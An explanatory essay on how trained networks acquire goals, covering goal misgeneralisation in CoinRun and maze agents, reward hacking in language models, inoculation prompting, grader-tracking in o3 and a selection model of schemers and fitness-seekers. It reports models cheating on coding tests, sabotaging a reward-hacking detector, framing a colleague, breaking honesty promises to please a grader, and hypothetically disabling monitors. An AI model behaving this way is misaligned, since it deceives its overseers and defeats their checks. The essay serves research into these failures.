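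Bad minima are no longer a leading worry, though nobody has proved that the largest models have none. Developers usually stop training a large language model when the budget runs out, while its loss is still falling, so the finished model isn't at a minimum of any kind. In reinforcement learning, training can also stall because there is nothing left to correct. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, used a method that compares several attempts at the same problem and strengthens the better ones. Once nearly every attempt earned full reward, the attempts no longer differed in reward and the model stopped changing.

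### Equal scores, different behaviour

Suppose that training always found the lowest possible loss. This still wouldn't settle what the network had learned to do. In the corridor, any two weights that add up to 1 give a loss of exactly 0, so all of these networks are global optima:

| Weight on coin | Weight on end | Loss in training | Output when the coin is 2 steps left and the end is 6 steps right |
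|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | −2 (moves to the coin) |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 2 (moves right) |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 6 (moves to the end) |

The first network can be changed gradually into the last without changing the loss, so the two are connected minima. They still behave completely differently once the coin is moved.

Gradient descent arrives at one of these networks for reasons unrelated to coins. The two slopes are always equal in training, so the gap between the weights never changes. Weights that start at 0 and 0 end at 0.5 and 0.5, and weights that start at 0 and 0.6 end at 0.2 and 0.8. The result also depends on the strength of the inputs. If the signal from the end of the corridor were three times as strong as the coin's, weights starting at 0 would end at 0.1 for the coin and 0.3 for the end, and the end would supply 90% of the output in training.

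Networks trained on the same objective can perform almost equally well on a test and still behave differently on other cases. In 2020 Thomas McCoy, Junghyun Min and Tal Linzen trained 100 copies of the language model BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies differed only in the random elements of their training, and all of them scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on the standard test. But their accuracy ranged from 0% to 66% on a simple kind of question that the test didn't cover, such as whether "the doctor visited the lawyer" implies "the lawyer visited the doctor".

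### Coins, mazes and keys

The corridor simplifies a well-known experiment from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021). The researchers trained agents to play CoinRun, a video game in which a figure starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The agents earned a reward of 10 for the coin and nothing for anything else. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agents still dodged the obstacles and ran to the end, generally ignoring the coin.

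The dodging shows that these agents kept their skills and used them to get to the wrong place. An agent that had lost its skills would just have blundered about.

The problem was much smaller when the coin was in a random place in just 2% of the training levels. Similarly, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent whose training coins were anywhere in the last fifth of the level later found coins anywhere. The learning algorithm can also make a difference. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained with a different algorithm learned to go for the coin when it was rewarded only on the original kind of training level, though it also practised on the changed levels without reward.

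Langosco and colleagues found other kinds of mismatch. In one maze, they rewarded an agent for reaching a yellow line, then made it choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time. The training objective had never distinguished shape from colour, so this was a mistake only if the designers cared about lines. In another maze, agents earned a reward for opening chests, which required keys. Keys were scarce in training, and when the researchers made them plentiful, the agents tended to collect every key before opening the remaining chests, even though the spare keys were useless.

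Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, looked for patterns in such choices. They trained 108 agents to reach an object of a particular colour and shape in a maze, then trained 96 of them again with a second target, which was sometimes the same as the first. They then tested each agent on 276 pairs of objects. Training hadn't dictated any of these choices, but they were mostly consistent. When Brown and Young scored each object using some of an agent's choices, the scores correctly predicted which object it would usually choose in about 90% of the remaining pairs.

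These agents preferred shape over colour, the reverse of the choice between the gem and the line, so there is no general rule about which feature agents prefer. Preferences from the first round of training also persisted through the second, and swapping the order of the rounds could change the result considerably. Even in a maze this simple, we therefore can't infer an agent's preferences from its final training objective without knowing its training history.

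### When cheating earns the reward

The coin agents earned their reward in training without cheating, but a language model learning to write code can often cheat, for instance by making a program stop before the tests run. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) defines reward hacking as behaviour that maximises the measured reward while bypassing or harming the intended objective.

In November 2025 Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published a study of what else a model learns when it learns to cheat. They told a model about ways to cheat, then trained it on coding tasks from Anthropic's training programme, chosen because the cheats worked on them. The model learned to cheat and, at about the same point, began to behave badly in unrelated tests. It cooperated with malicious users and reasoned about harmful goals. When the researchers asked it to help build a tool for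 detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work about 12% of the time.

The researchers then changed only a line in the training prompt, so that it described cheating as acceptable. The model still cheated more than 99% of the time, and its reward was almost the same as before, but its bad behaviour elsewhere fell by 75% to 90%.

This technique, inoculation prompting, also works on harmless habits. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained a model on answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. The model normally picked up both habits, but when every training prompt included the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", it later answered in English, often in capitals. Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the Spanish unsurprising, so training does less to change the model's general behaviour.

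However, the cheating doesn't necessarily disappear. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), two models cheated nearly 100% of the time with such a prompt and almost never without it. This suggests that they had learned to cheat when given the prompt, so a developer would want to be sure that no similar prompt appeared once the models were in use.

Other researchers have had mixed results with the Anthropic finding. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, tried to reproduce it with four openly available models. The models cheated reliably but showed bad behaviour only sometimes. In 65% of trials, one small model framed a human colleague for breaking financial rules, while other models and tests showed little change. According to Jose and Stastny, inoculation prompting had no measurable benefit in that study. *Reward Hacking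 Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* also describes cheating that didn't lead to extreme misbehaviour.

Jose and Stastny reproduced both effects using 103 coding problems with deliberately wrong tests. They ran the training several times with each set-up. Models that learned to cheat became more misaligned, but with an inoculation prompt they scored about the same as models that had never learned to cheat.

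The researchers also tried to change the model's view of cheating before reinforcement learning, by training it on about 56,000 invented documents that described cheating as a helpful way to find flaws. This seemed to work, as the model spoke well of cheating and held to that view when challenged. But after the same reinforcement learning, it behaved worse than models that hadn't seen the documents, with misalignment scores of 0.37 to 0.55 across runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36. The documents alone had made it somewhat worse on one test, though the gap remained when the researchers left that test out. The model's stated view of cheating was therefore a poor guide to how it would behave after reinforcement learning.

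### Does training make a network pursue reward?

It is tempting to think that a system which learns by reward must end up wanting reward. Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argued against this. His argument is easiest to see in the simplest rule for reinforcement learning:

θ_new = θ + ηR∇log π(a)

Here π(a) is the probability the network gave to the action it took, and R is the reward that followed. A positive reward makes the action more likely next time. The reward is only a multiplier in the update, so the network may never receive it as an input and needn't represent it.

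Turner calls an agent a reward optimiser if it reliably prefers reward without the task to the task without reward. For example, a reward optimiser trained to eat pizza would choose the reward signal over the pizza. He doubted that capable trained systems would generally be like this. The coin agents fit his view, since they ran past the coin even though it was the only thing they had been rewarded for reaching.

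One objection is that Turner's claim depends on the algorithm. He later limited it to methods that adjust behaviour directly, and *When is reward ever the optimization target* reports the writer Gwern's view that reward is the target for a broad range of other methods. That description seems fair for programs that learn to predict reward and then search for the actions with the highest prediction.

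The other objection is that a language model, unlike a maze agent, may know that it is in training and roughly what the grader rewards. Hard-coding the answers to a test doesn't show this, since a model could learn to do that as a habit. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, therefore changed what models believed about the grader. They trained one copy of a model on invented documents saying that the grader rewards finishing the task while company leaders prefer honesty, and a second copy on documents saying the reverse. If both copies do what their documents say the grader rewards, the reason can't simply be that they assume the developers want the same thing.

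They applied this to two versions of OpenAI's o3, from early and late in a training run that included no safety training. In the test, the model had promised a supervisor to be honest but could finish the task only by breaking its word:

| Version of o3 | Broke its promise, grader said to reward finishing | Broke its promise, grader said to reward honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

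By the late stage, the model's honesty depended heavily on what it had learned about the grader. This is strong evidence against the claim that reinforcement learning never produces a system that tracks reward. It doesn't show that the model valued reward for its own sake, because Højmark and colleagues also count systems that please the grader to achieve something else. The results also don't describe the version of o3 that OpenAI released.

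### The behavioural selection model

Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, proposed a more general account in December 2025. Their behavioural selection model treats training as selection among "cognitive patterns", the pieces of internal processing that drive an AI's behaviour. It predicts that the patterns most likely to survive are those whose actions during training cause training to keep them. In a later post, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, Mallen describes three kinds of pattern that would do well:

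- fitness-seekers, which aim at having influence after training, or at something close to it such as reward;
- schemers, which want that influence because it would help them achieve some other long-term goal;
- kludges, which combine many narrow aims that happened to work in training, such as flattering the user.

At their best, all three would act alike in training, but they could act very differently afterwards. A schemer might disable the systems that monitor it once it had the chance, while a kludge probably wouldn't pursue any plan very different from what had worked before. Selection on behaviour can't distinguish between patterns that behave identically, so the outcome must depend on something else, such as which pattern a network learns most easily.

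Mallen accepts that the model omits some important influences. An AI might change its aims by reflecting on them, or pick up new ones from other AIs after its release, much as people get many of their motives from their culture. The comparison of the three patterns also assumes that training has a single best behaviour.

The experiments also suggest that the model can't predict what a network will learn without a good deal of information about what the network was like before each stage of training. Brown and Young's agents ended up with different preferences when the same rounds of training came in a different order, and inoculation prompts changed what models learned from nearly identical behaviour. The model is therefore more useful for listing the motives that could explain a high score than for identifying the actual one.

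### How to establish a learned goal

One approach is to measure how well a goal explains behaviour. In 2018 Laurent Orseau and colleagues proposed comparing a description of a system as an agent pursuing a goal with a description of it as a device following a fixed rule. Suppose a figure goes right in ten corridors where the coin is on the left and the end is on the right. If an agent moves towards its goal 95% of the time, the probability of going right all ten times is about 60% for an agent seeking the end and about one in 10 trillion for one seeking the coin. That rules out the coin as the goal, but a device that always steps right would go right every time, so these corridors give no reason to think the figure has a goal at all. A corridor where the way to the end starts with a detour to the left would help to distinguish an agent seeking the end from such a device.

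Langosco and colleagues built this comparison into their definition of goal misgeneralisation, and tested the definition in a simple grid world. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) instead compares how well a model does on a task with how well it could do, judging by its skill at the task's separate parts. Most of the models fell short of their abilities. This measures how fully a model uses its abilities towards a goal it has been given, so it can't show whether the model has a goal of its own. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that goal-directedness can't be measured objectively. That seems too pessimistic for the coin agents, because one description predicts their new behaviour much better than the other.

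Tests on new inputs, such as the moved coin and the contradictory documents about graders, have produced the clearest results so far. Each test rules out some goals and leaves others possible. When the coin was moved, for example, the agents could have been trying to reach the wall at the end of the level or just to move right. Langosco and colleagues ran further experiments, which favoured "move right".

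A system may also behave differently because it is being tested. Højmark and colleagues give examples of models that recognised the conflict between grader and user as a test and chose accordingly. This doesn't require intelligence. In one of the stories Lehman and colleagues collected, the researcher Charles Ofria tested digital organisms in a separate environment and removed any that copied themselves faster than their parents. The organisms evolved to stop copying themselves whenever they met the test's inputs, and kept copying themselves as usual elsewhere.

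Researchers can look inside the network instead. In 2023 Ulisse Mini and colleagues studied an agent that had learned to find cheese in a maze, and identified 11 channels in its network that tracked where the cheese was. They could partly control where the agent went by altering these channels. They also found that the agent pursued different targets in different situations, so the network may not have had a single goal.

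Large language models provide some similar evidence. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that about 5% of sampled training episodes showed signs that Claude Opus 4.8 was aware of a grader, even where neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading. In Claude Fable 5, suppressing the internal representation of a grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward. This is better evidence than a correlation because it shows that the representation affected what the model did, but it doesn't show what the model would do if no grader were present. *From personas to intentions towards a science of motivations* proposes, but does not demonstrate, combining behaviour, explanations and internal evidence to reconstruct a model's values.

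Garson's version of the selected-effects theory, a philosophical theory of function, might offer another way to interpret a network's parts. A network has no ancestors in the biological sense, but Garson's version also counts selection within a single body, and training strengthens some parts of a network and weakens others according to their effect on the score.

In a coin agent, training strengthened the part that makes it run right because running right led to the coin, which brought the reward. The part's function could therefore be to move the agent right or to get it to the coin. Sober's toy doesn't help us choose between these, because colour had no influence on which balls fell through, whereas moving right and reaching the coin were both steps on the way to the reward. If the function is to reach the coin, the part malfunctions when the coin is somewhere else. That sounds reasonable,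 but the agent's behaviour is still organised around getting to the end of the level. We can learn from the part's function what training favoured, but we would have to move the coin to find out what the agent pursues.
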